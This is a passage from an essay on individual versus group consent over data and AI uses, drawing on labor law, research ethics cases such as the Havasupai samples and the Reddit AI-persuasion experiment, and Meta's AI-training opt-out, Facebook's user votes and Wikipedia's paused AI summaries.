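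So an individual veto over the record needs a collective agreement or a law on what the employer may do with the results. Someone must also decide beforehand whether to measure teams or individuals. If the employer measures the combined speed of ten-person teams, no manager sees any one worker's pace, but nobody can opt out without changing her team's figure. If it measures individuals, each can opt out, but those who stay in are easier to discipline. Many workers might prefer the team measure even though it leaves them no personal choice. A rule that assigns separable uses to individuals can't settle who chooses the design, because the design determines whether a use is separable. A union is better placed than 100 individuals to bargain over the design, and it could then leave the remaining choices to each worker.

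A defensible version of the principle would let a person refuse uses of her own face, voice or recorded behavior where the operator can exempt her at reasonable cost. The group would bargain over designs, prices, shared targets and protection for people who refuse. A majority could then negotiate better terms for the seven objectors who are asked for their fingerprints, but it couldn't agree on their behalf to provide them.

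### Limits that no one can waive

Emotion recognition is separable too, since an employer that gives warehouse workers headsets could analyze one worker's voice for signs of anger and not her neighbor's. The principle would let each worker decide, but EU law doesn't. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for a worker's consent or a union's agreement.

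In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so software that guesses a worker's mood from her typed messages may fall outside it. The Act also doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, so an employer could still use a camera to detect that a forklift driver is falling asleep.

EU legislators gave two main reasons for the ban. One is that the technology is unreliable, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. An agreement can't fix an inaccurate headset, but this reason may weaken as the technology improves, and it would also support testing such systems instead of banning them. The other reason is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which better software won't change.

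When bargaining power is unequal, having the option to agree can make people worse off. Suppose ten people apply for a warehouse job that is worth $5,000 a year more to each of them than her next best choice. Emotion tracking would be worth $200 a year to the employer, and each applicant would pay $1,000 a year to avoid it. If the law forbids tracking, the employer still hires one of the ten. If the law allows tracking with consent, the employer can ask all ten to agree, and each will say yes rather than lose the job. Whoever is hired is then $1,000 a year worse off than under the ban, and the employer is $200 better off.

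This argument doesn't justify every ban. If tracking were worth $1,500 to the employer, it could offer workers $1,200 in extra pay, and both sides would gain. A union could refuse the first deal and accept this one, but a ban prevents both. The argument is strongest where workers have no union, or where the use would weaken the union itself. A ban can also override people who would sincerely like the tool. The Commission's guidelines reduce this problem by letting a call center use emotion recognition only to train its staff, provided the results are kept from the personnel department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion.

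The GDPR already allows for limits of this kind. It generally prohibits processing data that reveal someone's health, religion or trade union membership. A person can lift the prohibition by giving explicit consent, but EU or national law may take away that power. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive sets firm limits that cover people who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, including the self-employed.

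The directive bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to collect data while a person isn't working or offering to work. Platforms also may not use these systems to infer traits such as ethnic origin, health or union membership, or to predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights, including the right to organize. According to the preamble, platform workers often can't refuse consent without harming their position, so platforms shouldn't rely on their consent.

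The ban on predicting who will organize is the easiest to defend, because such a tool exposes the workers who refuse it and could weaken the union that would have to approve it. A ban on collecting data off duty is more debatable, because a courier might want an app to record her journey home as evidence of how long she is away. She can still record it herself, and the ban saves her colleagues from explaining why they won't share their own off-duty data.

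These limits don't apply to the warehouse, because an ordinary employer isn't a digital labor platform. If its system predicted which workers would join a union, the workers would have to rely on the GDPR and national labor law. A courier may have to wait for the limits to take effect. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and if a government is late, a worker generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

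## Community permission in research on human subjects

A union contract can bind a worker who would have said no, but research ethics has mostly not given communities that power over their members. It began with protecting the individual subject, and when researchers later started asking communities for permission too, individuals generally kept the right to refuse.

American research ethics focuses on the individual largely because of the Belmont Report of 1979. Congress had created the commission that wrote it after newspapers revealed that government doctors had left about 400 Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades in order to study them. The commission based the duty to obtain informed consent on the principle of respect for persons. It addressed groups mainly under another principle, justice, which forbids researchers to put the risks of research disproportionately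 on people who are poor, institutionalized or from a minority. This principle protects groups from exploitation but does not give them a say in the research.

In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* (2000), Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel argued that protecting individual subjects was no longer enough, especially in genetics, where a study of some members of a community can affect them all. They proposed listing the relevant characteristics of communities, classifying communities by those characteristics, and determining which ones a community must have for each possible protection to apply. Researchers should then consult some communities and seek their consent, only consult others, and add no protections for the rest.

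Asking a community for consent makes sense only if someone has the authority to give it. A self-governing tribe has a government that can do so. People with HIV have organizations that researchers can consult, but no government that can commit them to a study. The shoppers whom Target's software classed as pregnant had no organization or government, so under this approach nobody could have given permission on their behalf.

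### Gatekeepers in cluster trials

In a cluster randomized trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as hospital wards, schools or villages, to different treatments. They may do this because the treatment reaches everyone at once, as an advertising campaign against smoking does, or because people in the same ward would copy each other. A gatekeeper is the person or body, such as a school principal, that researchers ask for permission to include a group.

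The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) says that if a trial could substantially affect a group's interests, researchers should get permission from a gatekeeper with legitimate authority. A gatekeeper has that authority to the extent that her position gives her the power to decide for the group and its members recognize that power. A school principal, for example, might consider whether the school has enough staff and whether teachers and pupils are likely to be willing to take part. Her permission lets the school enter the trial, but it doesn't replace the consent of the people researchers will study.

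The statement also rules out proxy consent by gatekeepers. A proxy normally decides for someone who can't decide for herself, and should know that person's values well. A principal doesn't know the values of 600 pupils and their teachers, and most of the adults among them can decide for themselves. Researchers should also consult the group if the trial could substantially affect it, but they may reject its suggestions for good reasons.

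An ethics committee, not the gatekeeper, can waive individual consent, but only if the trial isn't feasible without the waiver and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life. Randomizing groups rather than individuals isn't itself a reason for a waiver.

When a trial waives individual consent, patients may still have some choice, but how much varies. In *Routine Versus Clinically Indicated Replacement of Peripheral Intravenous Catheters in Adults*, researchers in Seoul compared replacing catheters every 96 hours with replacing them only when necessary. Whole wards followed one policy or the other, but a patient could decline the study procedures or ask for a new catheter at any time. *Benzodiazepine-Free Cardiac Anesthesia for Reduction of Postoperative Delirium* compared drug policies at 20 North American heart surgery centers. Patients received a letter about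 the study and could keep their information out of it, which is a much smaller choice than refusing the drug policy.

Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, question whether calling a drug's use a hospital policy makes it a group treatment when doctors still give the drug to one patient at a time. Similarly, a use of AI may look inseparable only because the organization chose to apply it to everybody, as with the warehouse's pace target.

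Goldstein and colleagues reviewed 53 publications and found 24 questions that the Ottawa Statement leaves open. One is when a gatekeeper may refuse permission for a study. Hospital administrators might block a study because it could expose weaknesses in their hospital's care. An employer asked to allow research on whether its pace system injures workers would have a similar motive. Another question is what researchers owe to bystanders, such as people bitten by mosquitoes that researchers release to test a way of controlling dengue. These bystanders don't meet the statement's definition of research participants, so its consent rules don't cover them. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reported that a revision of the statement was still in preparation in January 2026.

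### Emergency research and consultation

A patient who arrives unconscious and bleeding can't consent to an experimental treatment, and her family may not arrive in time. The American rule for such trials is section 50.24 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (eCFR). A review board may approve a trial without everyone's consent if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research could directly benefit them. The rule also requires that researchers can neither identify likely patients in advance nor get consent from a legal representative before treatment has to begin.

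The researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come. They must publicly disclose the plans and risks before the trial starts and the results afterward. During the trial, they must try, where feasible, to reach a patient's representative or relative while there is still time to object. A patient who recovers is entitled to know that she was in the study and to leave it without penalty.

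The rule requires community consultation but leaves the decision to the review board. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* therefore overstates the community's role when it describes this arrangement as one in which "in essence the community 'consents'". If most people at the public meetings oppose a trial, the board may well turn it down, but the rule doesn't require it to.

Some people could refuse in advance to take part in the trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute for patients in hemorrhagic shock. Relias Media's *You can't do emergency research in a vacuum* describes how investigators advertised in English and Spanish, held community meetings and gave a "no participation" bracelet to anyone who asked. The bracelet made the trial separable, but only for people who had heard about it and were willing to wear it in case of a serious accident, so a visitor from another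 city had practically no chance to refuse.

The trial enrolled 714 patients. Within 30 days, 13.4 percent of those assigned to PolyHeme had died, compared with 9.6 percent of those who got standard care. The difference could have been due to chance, and a bad result doesn't show that the review boards were wrong to approve the trial. Even so, "the community agreed" would be a poor answer to a bereaved family. A better answer is that the patient couldn't decide, existing treatment was unsatisfactory, and the trial offered her a reasonable prospect of benefit. None of those reasons depends on the community's agreement. Consultation can still improve the trial and alert people who want to refuse.

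### The Havasupai blood samples

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to decide as groups, since many have their own governments and a history of outsiders taking land and human remains without asking. The usual standard is free, prior and informed consent, which means that a people agrees through its own institutions, without coercion, before a project begins and with adequate information. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) applies this standard to land and legislation, among other matters, and separately recognizes a right to control cultural heritage, including "human and genetic resources".

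People disagree about whether the standard amounts to a veto. In several places the declaration requires governments to consult "in order to obtain" consent, which could mean that they must get it or only that they must sincerely try. The stricter reading is more common in research. A tribe that controls access to its territory can keep researchers out, as the Navajo Nation did in 2002 when it imposed a moratorium on genetic research. But a tribe's permission doesn't replace individual consent. Canada's national policy on research ethics, for example, requires researchers to engage an Indigenous community whose welfare a study is likely to affect, and still to seek each participant's consent.

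The case of the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live in the Grand Canyon, is the best-known example of why individual signatures may not be enough. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected about 200 blood samples from members, who understood that the research concerned diabetes, which was common in the tribe. The consent form was broader and referred to the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this other research in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university.

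The tribe banned the university's researchers from its land, and the tribe and some of its members sued. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members, returning the remaining samples and promising other help to the tribe. The geneticist who had led the work, Therese Markow, maintained that the participants had consented to broader research. Because the case settled, no court decided whether they had.

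Much of the dispute fits the individual view. A form that mentions "behavioral/medical disorders" may cover schizophrenia, but it hardly covers ancient migration. By O'Neill's reasoning about tissue and organs, then, the donors hadn't consented to migration research. Better forms would have fixed this part of the problem.

Even if the form had said "we will study where your ancestors came from" and the same 200 people had signed it, the other 450 would still have seen scientists publish a history of their people that contradicts the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon. That account is also part of the tribe's claim to the land. The 450 would also have borne any stigma from findings about inbreeding. This is data spillover, but the tribe, unlike Target's pregnant customers, has a government that can object.

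When a tribal council vetoes a study, it also refuses on behalf of members who want to take part, perhaps because they are curious about their ancestry. Such a member can still send her saliva to a commercial testing company without the council's permission, and her results will reveal something about her relatives anyway. It seems reasonable for the council to control studies that recruit people as Havasupai and publish conclusions about the Havasupai, but much less reasonable for it to control what a member does with her own sample in a study of thousands of Americans.

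### Māori speech data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has applied similar ideas to AI. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading sentences in te reo Māori, the Māori language, so it could build speech recognition. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people contributed 310 hours of speech in ten days. The first model trained on these recordings transcribed the language with 86 percent accuracy.

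The speakers volunteered individually, but no speaker decides alone who may use the collection. Te Hiku describes itself as a guardian of the data, not an owner. Its license, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship, lets others use the data only for agreed purposes that benefit Māori people. Te Hiku turned down an American company that wanted to pay for recordings. Te Hiku's staff feared that outsiders would build products from the language and sell them back to the Māori, whom New Zealand's schools had once punished for speaking it.

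This arrangement suits speech data better than individual consent alone. One person's recordings are of little use for training a model, and the finished model represents everyone's language, including that of people who recorded nothing. The guardian can negotiate over how the data is used, as a union can, and can continue after the recording ends because it still holds the data.

Te Hiku controls only the data it holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including 1,381 hours labeled as Māori. That is more than four times what Te Hiku had gathered in its own collection campaign. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori for the audio. A license can't stop a company from using recordings it finds elsewhere, so a community's permission has little effect unless the law or the company's own policy requires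 it. Even a company that wanted permission might not know whom to ask, because Te Hiku works closely with the tribes of its region, while people speak te reo Māori throughout New Zealand.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Online platforms can run experiments on groups far larger than a village, often without anyone noticing. In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether emotions spread between people who don't meet. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

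For some users, the software hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the feed was viewed. Other users lost negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words and fewer negative ones.

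Facebook treated users' acceptance of its data use policy when they joined as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, said its review board had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later published an expression of concern that the data collection might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. Facebook defended the research as important, but Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the company later admitted it had gone about it the wrong way.

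The policy failed the specificity condition, because users who agree to let a company use their data haven't agreed to let it hide their friends' good news. But the risk to most users was probably minimal, and an ethics committee could reasonably have approved the study if Facebook had told people afterward and let them withdraw their data. Facebook's users had no representative body that could have given permission for all of them. On Weijer and Emanuel's approach, Facebook still can't assume permission when no such body exists, and the available safeguard is individual consent or an independent committee's waiver.

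### AI accounts on r/changemyview

The Reddit forum r/changemyview had moderators whom researchers could have asked for permission. People post an opinion there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the forum had 3.8 million users and banned bots and undisclosed AI content.

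Researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on Reddit to learn how persuasive they were. The team started with 34 accounts, but within two weeks shadow bans had hidden 21 of them from other users. The other 13 together posted 10 to 15 comments a day, totaling 1,783 over four months, according to The Decoder. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that a second AI searched users' posting histories to guess their age, race, gender, location and politics, so that the replies could exploit these details.

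It is unclear exactly what the university's ethics committee approved. The committee reviewed the study in April 2024 as one of four in a project on political polarization. The university says the committee called the study "exceptionally" challenging and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice wasn't legally binding. The researchers say the committee approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. The moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, say the committee approved a plan to make arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again.

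The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment. The moderators then informed users, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's reply that the risks were minimal, the insights were important and suppressing publication would be disproportionate. By the moderators' account, the university also gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Swissinfo reports that the university later said this person had left in September 2024 and begun the study only afterward, so the researchers were responsible.

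After the public outcry, the team apologized and decided not to publish. It also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit removed the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies start.

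The team's best argument was that people behave differently if they know a machine is trying to persuade them, and that malicious users of AI won't warn anyone. The team's draft reported that the AI replies earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. If that is right, forums have good reason to want to know. But Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* points out that the study didn't control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts, which weakens both the finding and the case for overriding the rules to get it.

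The team could also have avoided full disclosure without deceiving everybody. When full information would bias a trial, the Ottawa Statement recommends changing what participants are told instead of dropping consent. With the moderators' agreement, the team could have announced that some comments over the next year would come from AI and excluded anyone who objected. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without posting anything there. That test was less realistic, but it didn't require deceiving anyone in the forum.

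The moderators said they would have declined if the researchers had asked. Expecting a refusal doesn't make asking infeasible, and it is a poor reason for an ethics committee to waive consent, because it suggests that the participants would mind.

The disagreement over risk depends partly on whether one counts harm to the community as well as harm to individuals. The AI comments made up about 0.2 percent of the forum's posts, so a typical user would rarely have seen one, and most of those who did probably suffered little. But anyone who reads a moving personal story there now has a reason to wonder whether a person wrote it. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* quotes the moderators as arguing that "community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals". The Ottawa Statement likewise warns that trials can pose risks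 that are minor for each person but significant for the group.

### Why a group's no counts for more than its yes

Moderators are volunteers whom the forum's members usually don't elect, so one may doubt that they can speak for 3.8 million people. That would matter a great deal if they had said yes, but it matters less for a refusal, which doesn't commit members to anything. Members had joined under rules the moderators set, and a refusal would have changed nothing for them.

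The other research arrangements treat a group's yes and no differently too.

| Setting | The group's role | Can its refusal stop the study? | Can its agreement replace individual consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster trial | A gatekeeper gives permission | Yes, for that ward, school or village | No, only an ethics committee can waive consent |
| Emergency research | Representatives give their views | Not by itself | No, the regulation and the review board allow the exception |
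| Research with an Indigenous people | Its own institutions give permission | Usually | No |

Where research requires community permission, it normally requires individual consent as well. Individual consent can be waived for reasons such as low risk or a medical emergency, but someone other than the individual's community makes that decision. These waivers therefore don't make the community's permission a substitute for the individual's consent.

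Labor law is different partly because a workplace needs some rules about hours and pay, whereas a study usually doesn't have to happen. If a tribe and a university can't agree on a study, the university loses some data. A warehouse needs a shift schedule to operate, but it doesn't need workers' fingerprints or records of their pace. To collect those, an employer following the research rule would need the union's permission for the system and each worker's consent to her own part in it.

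*Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* describes a growing number of cluster trials that waive consent without proper justification. An employer could do the same with an AI system by borrowing the language of research ethics and declaring the system low-risk and consent impractical.

### From a trial to a permanent system

Permission for a study covers a limited period, and much of its justification depends on that limit. Suppose the warehouse tests a discipline flag that gives each worker a 0.5 percent chance a month of an undeserved warning. Her risk of receiving at least one is about 1.5 percent over a three-month trial and about 45 percent over ten years. A committee could reasonably judge the trial to be low-risk, but that judgment wouldn't cover permanent use of the system.

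The people change as well. If 40 percent of the workers leave each year, regardless of how long they have been there, only about 22 of the original 100 will remain after three years, and their 78 replacements will never have had a say. A trial is also easier to justify because researchers don't yet know whether the new system is better, and someone with the power to stop the trial may be monitoring the results. Once the trial ends, there is less uncertainty and the monitoring usually stops.

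Some trials are hard to tell apart from a rollout. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the new treatment and switches to it at a randomly chosen time, until all of them have it. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues found that almost half of the stepped-wedge trials with a statement about patients' consent reported waiving it or not obtaining it, and many gave no clear reason. If an employer introduced an AI schedule in forty warehouses this way, permission for "a trial" would in effect be permission for the whole deployment, unless somebody had to approve its continuation.

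Deployment doesn't always seem to need more permission than research, though. A hospital can usually adopt either of two ordinary drug policies without asking patients, yet it faces an ethics review if it assigns the policies at random to find out which is better. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 2019) found across 16 studies that people often disapproved of such comparisons even when they didn't object to imposing either policy on everyone. Facebook's defenders similarly argued that the company's software was already choosing which posts people saw without asking them.

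This is a strong argument against making harmless comparisons difficult. If trials have strict rules and deployment has none, organizations have a reason to deploy systems without testing them. But the inconsistency can also be a reason to set stricter requirements for deployment. If hiding cheerful posts for a week requires some form of permission, hiding them for years because angry posts keep people online longer seems to require at least as much.

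The warehouse could sensibly let permission for the schedule expire after a year or two and have the current workers decide, based on the results, whether to renew it. Recording workers' pace would also need each worker's consent, which new workers would give or refuse when they arrived. The waiver is harder to adapt because in research an ethics committee, not the researchers, decides whether consent is infeasible and the risk is minimal, and a warehouse has no such committee. An employer that wants to skip individual consent would need someone independent to judge its reasons, like the chair of a German conciliation committee.

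## Votes, opt-outs and citizen panels on online platforms

The users of a large online platform are mostly strangers and may number in the billions. They usually have no body that speaks for them, whereas warehouse workers can elect a works council and a tribe has a government that researchers can write to. Platforms that want to use AI on their users or their users' data have tried four substitutes, which differ in who decides and in whether the company has to accept the decision.

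| Method | Who decides | Must the company comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Each user, about her own data | In Europe, largely, for the data her objection covers |
| Vote | The users who turn out | Only if turnout reaches a threshold the company has set |
| Community decision | The volunteers who keep the platform going | Not legally, but they can stop working |
| Invited panel | The company, after hearing the panel | No |

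### Meta's opt-out in Europe

In June 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train generative AI models on their posts and pictures unless they objected. The Norwegian Consumer Council, in its *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024), accused Meta of deliberately making it hard to object through deceptive design and vague wording. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, as Pesch (2025) recounts in *AI hot mess*, and the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay the training.

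In April 2025 Meta announced a narrower plan to train on adults' public posts and comments and people's exchanges with its AI assistant. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it wouldn't train on private messages. Pesch points out that Meta's instructions contain an exception for messages that someone in the chat shares with the AI. Training began on May 27.

Objecting has since become easier. According to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026), it takes about a minute, and Meta has said it accepts every objection, with or without a reason. But the right to object depends on where someone lives. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026) found the option in her settings when she made her connection appear to come from London, but not when it came from the United States.

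Meta doesn't seem to have published how many people objected. The best evidence on what users wanted is a survey of 1,000 German Meta users that noyb commissioned from the Gallup Institute. noyb (2025) reports that 7 percent wanted Meta to use their data for AI training and that 27 percent hadn't heard of the plan. MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025) reports that 66 percent didn't want their data used this way. Only about 40 percent remembered seeing Meta's notices.

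noyb was campaigning against the training, and people who tell an interviewer that they object may not mind enough to fill in a form. Still, the survey shows how much depended on the default. noyb counts at least 274 million Meta users in the EU. If Germans are typical, asking for opt-in consent would have given Meta the data of perhaps 19 million people. The opt-out gave it the data of everyone who did nothing, including many of the more than 70 million who had never heard of the plan.

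### The Cologne ruling

Meta relied on its "legitimate interest", not on treating users' silence as consent. The French court accepted the same legal ground for Amazon's scanners. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but on May 23, 2025 the court refused, holding after a preliminary review that Meta's interest was sufficient. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that this applies even to sensitive information that people have posted themselves, such as facts about their health. The court noted that Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and told users of their right to object, according to Mondaq, which adds that the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

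Lawyers disagree about the decision. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, finds it convincing and consistent with the views of the Irish regulator and the European Data Protection Board. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable". Pesch, a law professor, argues that the GDPR doesn't allow a company to process sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest, and that the court approved the training without examining what Meta would use the models for.

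Two people who attended the hearing, one of whom was involved on the association's side, told Pesch that the judges had suggested waiting two or three months or starting with data from only one of Meta's platforms, and that Meta had rejected both ideas. A works council might have won such a compromise by making it a condition of its agreement. The consumer association had no agreement to offer and no work to withhold, so Meta had no reason to compromise once the court ruled against the association.

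Later cases haven't settled the matter. A Dutch foundation applied to a second German court in June 2025, a month after the training started. The court dismissed the application in August as not urgent because the foundation had known of the plan since April. Digi.no reports that a complaint to the Irish regulator was still open in November 2026.

Delay in deciding whether Meta's AI training is lawful favors Meta. An objection can't undo past training, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) from Hamburg's data protection authority. A preliminary ruling against Meta would have delayed its training by some months, while the ruling in its favor has had permanent effects on users, even if a court later decides that the training was unlawful.

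### Pictures that other people post

Tobias Judin of the Norwegian data protection authority told Digi.no that the opt-out is also limited to what a person posts herself. If a friend who hasn't objected posts a picture of her, Meta can train on it. Pesch adds that the same applies to people who have never used Facebook, and that nobody can object to what an institution's account shares about them.

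Suppose 20 people have each posted a public picture of the same friend. Even if each had an independent 90 percent chance of having objected to Meta training on their posts, the chance that all 20 had objected would be only about 12 percent. Judin concludes that it is almost impossible for someone to be sure Meta isn't training on their data, even if they delete their accounts.

Pesch concedes that Meta gave its users more control than its rivals did. Users of X, for example, learned mainly from one viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their tweets by default. Meta's year of notice also gave privacy groups time to go to court. But the opt-out lets users decide only about part of their own data, while Meta decides whether to train at all and what to do with the models.

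### Norwegian publishers take Meta to court

Some of Meta's business users have had more success. In October 2026 the company announced terms that would have let it use content from websites connected to business accounts to develop and train its products. News publishers feared that Meta would collect their articles, including paywalled ones. EconoTimes' *Norwegian Publishers Ask Court to Pause Meta Terms Over AI Concerns* (2026) reports that ten Norwegian media organizations applied for an injunction. Meta replied that the terms concerned advertising and business products and were unrelated to scraping news.

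The Oslo District Court ruled for the publishers on October 28, according to *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), an announcement by their trade association, Mediebedriftene. The order bars Meta from introducing the change until there is a final ruling on whether it is lawful. Meta had already postponed the terms and removed the word "train". In early November it suspended them everywhere, as Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*. By then Britain's competition authority had announced an investigation, and many artists and small businesses were angry, so it is hard to tell how much the Norwegian case contributed to the suspension.

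An association with 180 companies backed the publishers' case, and the publishers won a ruling before the terms took effect. The consumer association in Cologne also sued in time but lost, so being organized wasn't enough by itself. The publishers' victory is also limited, because the advertising terms still in force already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*).

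### Facebook's votes

Facebook let its users vote on its rules three times. After users protested new terms in 2009, the company promised them a choice between the old and new documents whenever a proposed change attracted enough comments. The result would be binding if at least 30 percent of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

| Vote | Users | Votes needed to bind | Votes cast | Result | What Facebook did |
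|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | Over 600,000 | About 75% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 87% against the new documents | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 | 88% against the new documents | Adopted them |

Facebook's first vote fell far short of the turnout threshold. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) put turnout at 0.32 percent. Facebook said it would treat the result as valid anyway and would consider lowering the threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. Accepting the result was easy because the voters had agreed with the company. When voters disagreed with it in June 2012, Facebook said the vote was only advisory because turnout had missed the threshold (Benton Institute's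 *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*).

In December 2012, Facebook users voted on a proposal that included abolishing such votes. The Daily Dot reported that more than 20,000 comments had triggered the vote. Users voted 589,141 to 79,731 to keep the existing documents rather than adopt the new ones, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012). Elliot Schrage, a vice-president, announced that the company would adopt the changes. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), he said that Facebook had emailed users about the vote and shown it in their news feeds, and that their comments had already led to clearer wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliates.

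The turnout threshold for binding Facebook was too high to reach in practice. Turnout in December would have had to be about 450 times higher, with nearly 500 people voting every second for seven days. At Hyundai, 79 percent of the union's members voted on their contract, but they were voting on their own pay, and the union could remind them at work.

A turnout threshold can also let one side win by not voting. If 299 million users had voted to keep the old documents and nobody had voted for the new ones, Facebook could have ignored the result. If another two million had then voted for the new documents, turnout would have passed 300 million and their side's defeat would have become binding. The company's supporters therefore did best by not voting, and the rule in effect counted everyone who had never heard of the vote as a supporter. Meta's opt-out treats users who don't respond in much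 the same way.

It was fair for Facebook to want some threshold, because without one a small campaign could set the rules for a billion people. The 589,141 people who voted to keep the old documents were self-selected and made up about one in 1,700 users. Max Schrems, who later founded noyb, had encouraged users to demand a vote in 2012, and people who answer such a call probably care about privacy more than most.

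But a lower threshold or a smaller sample could have dealt with this. A random sample of 1,000 users would have measured all users' opinion to within about three percentage points, if those chosen had answered. That would have been better evidence of what users wanted than the 668,872 votes, though it would have left a billion people without a vote.

### Wikipedia's editors and the AI summaries

On June 2, 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced a test of AI-written summaries at the top of articles. The test would run for two weeks on the mobile site and show summaries only to readers who opted in, according to Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause*. ITC.ua reports that the idea came from a discussion about making articles easier to understand, held at a Wikipedia conference in 2024.

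Volunteer editors replied with comments such as "Yuck" and "strongest possible oppose". One begged the Foundation not to test the summaries anywhere, predicting "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* reports. The Foundation paused the test within days, after dozens of comments, whereas 589,141 votes on Facebook had not stopped that company's plans.

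The editors had no more legal power over the Foundation than Facebook's users had over Facebook, but they do work that the Foundation can't easily replace. Roughly 40,000 people make at least five edits a month to the English Wikipedia, and if a tenth of them stopped, many articles would soon be out of date or full of vandalism. If a tenth of the people who voted in December 2012 had left Facebook, it would have lost 0.007 percent of its users. Editors can also leave and take the encyclopedia with them, because its license lets anyone copy the text. In 2002 a group of Spanish editors did this over the possibility of advertising and set up a rival site. Editors also already had somewhere to organize, because they discuss everything on public pages.

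Volunteer moderators have had mixed results from refusing to work. In June 2023 they closed thousands of Reddit forums in protest at new charges for access to the site's data, which Reddit defended partly by pointing to AI companies that were using the data for free. Reddit kept the charges and threatened to replace moderators who didn't reopen their forums. The same month, moderators of the programming site Stack Overflow went on strike because the company had restricted their power to remove answers that looked AI-written. After two months of negotiation, they and the company agreed on criteria for removing such answers, which is about as close as volunteers on a platform have come to a collective agreement.

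It is less clear that Wikipedia's editors were entitled to decide about the summaries. The feature was separable, since readers who didn't opt in would have seen the same page as before. Readers who struggle with technical English might have been glad of a summary, and nobody asked them. The editors' best answer is that a false summary under Wikipedia's name damages the whole encyclopedia's reputation, and readers can't opt out of that damage. That is plausible for a permanent feature, but a two-week test would have risked much less and might have shown how often the summaries were wrong.

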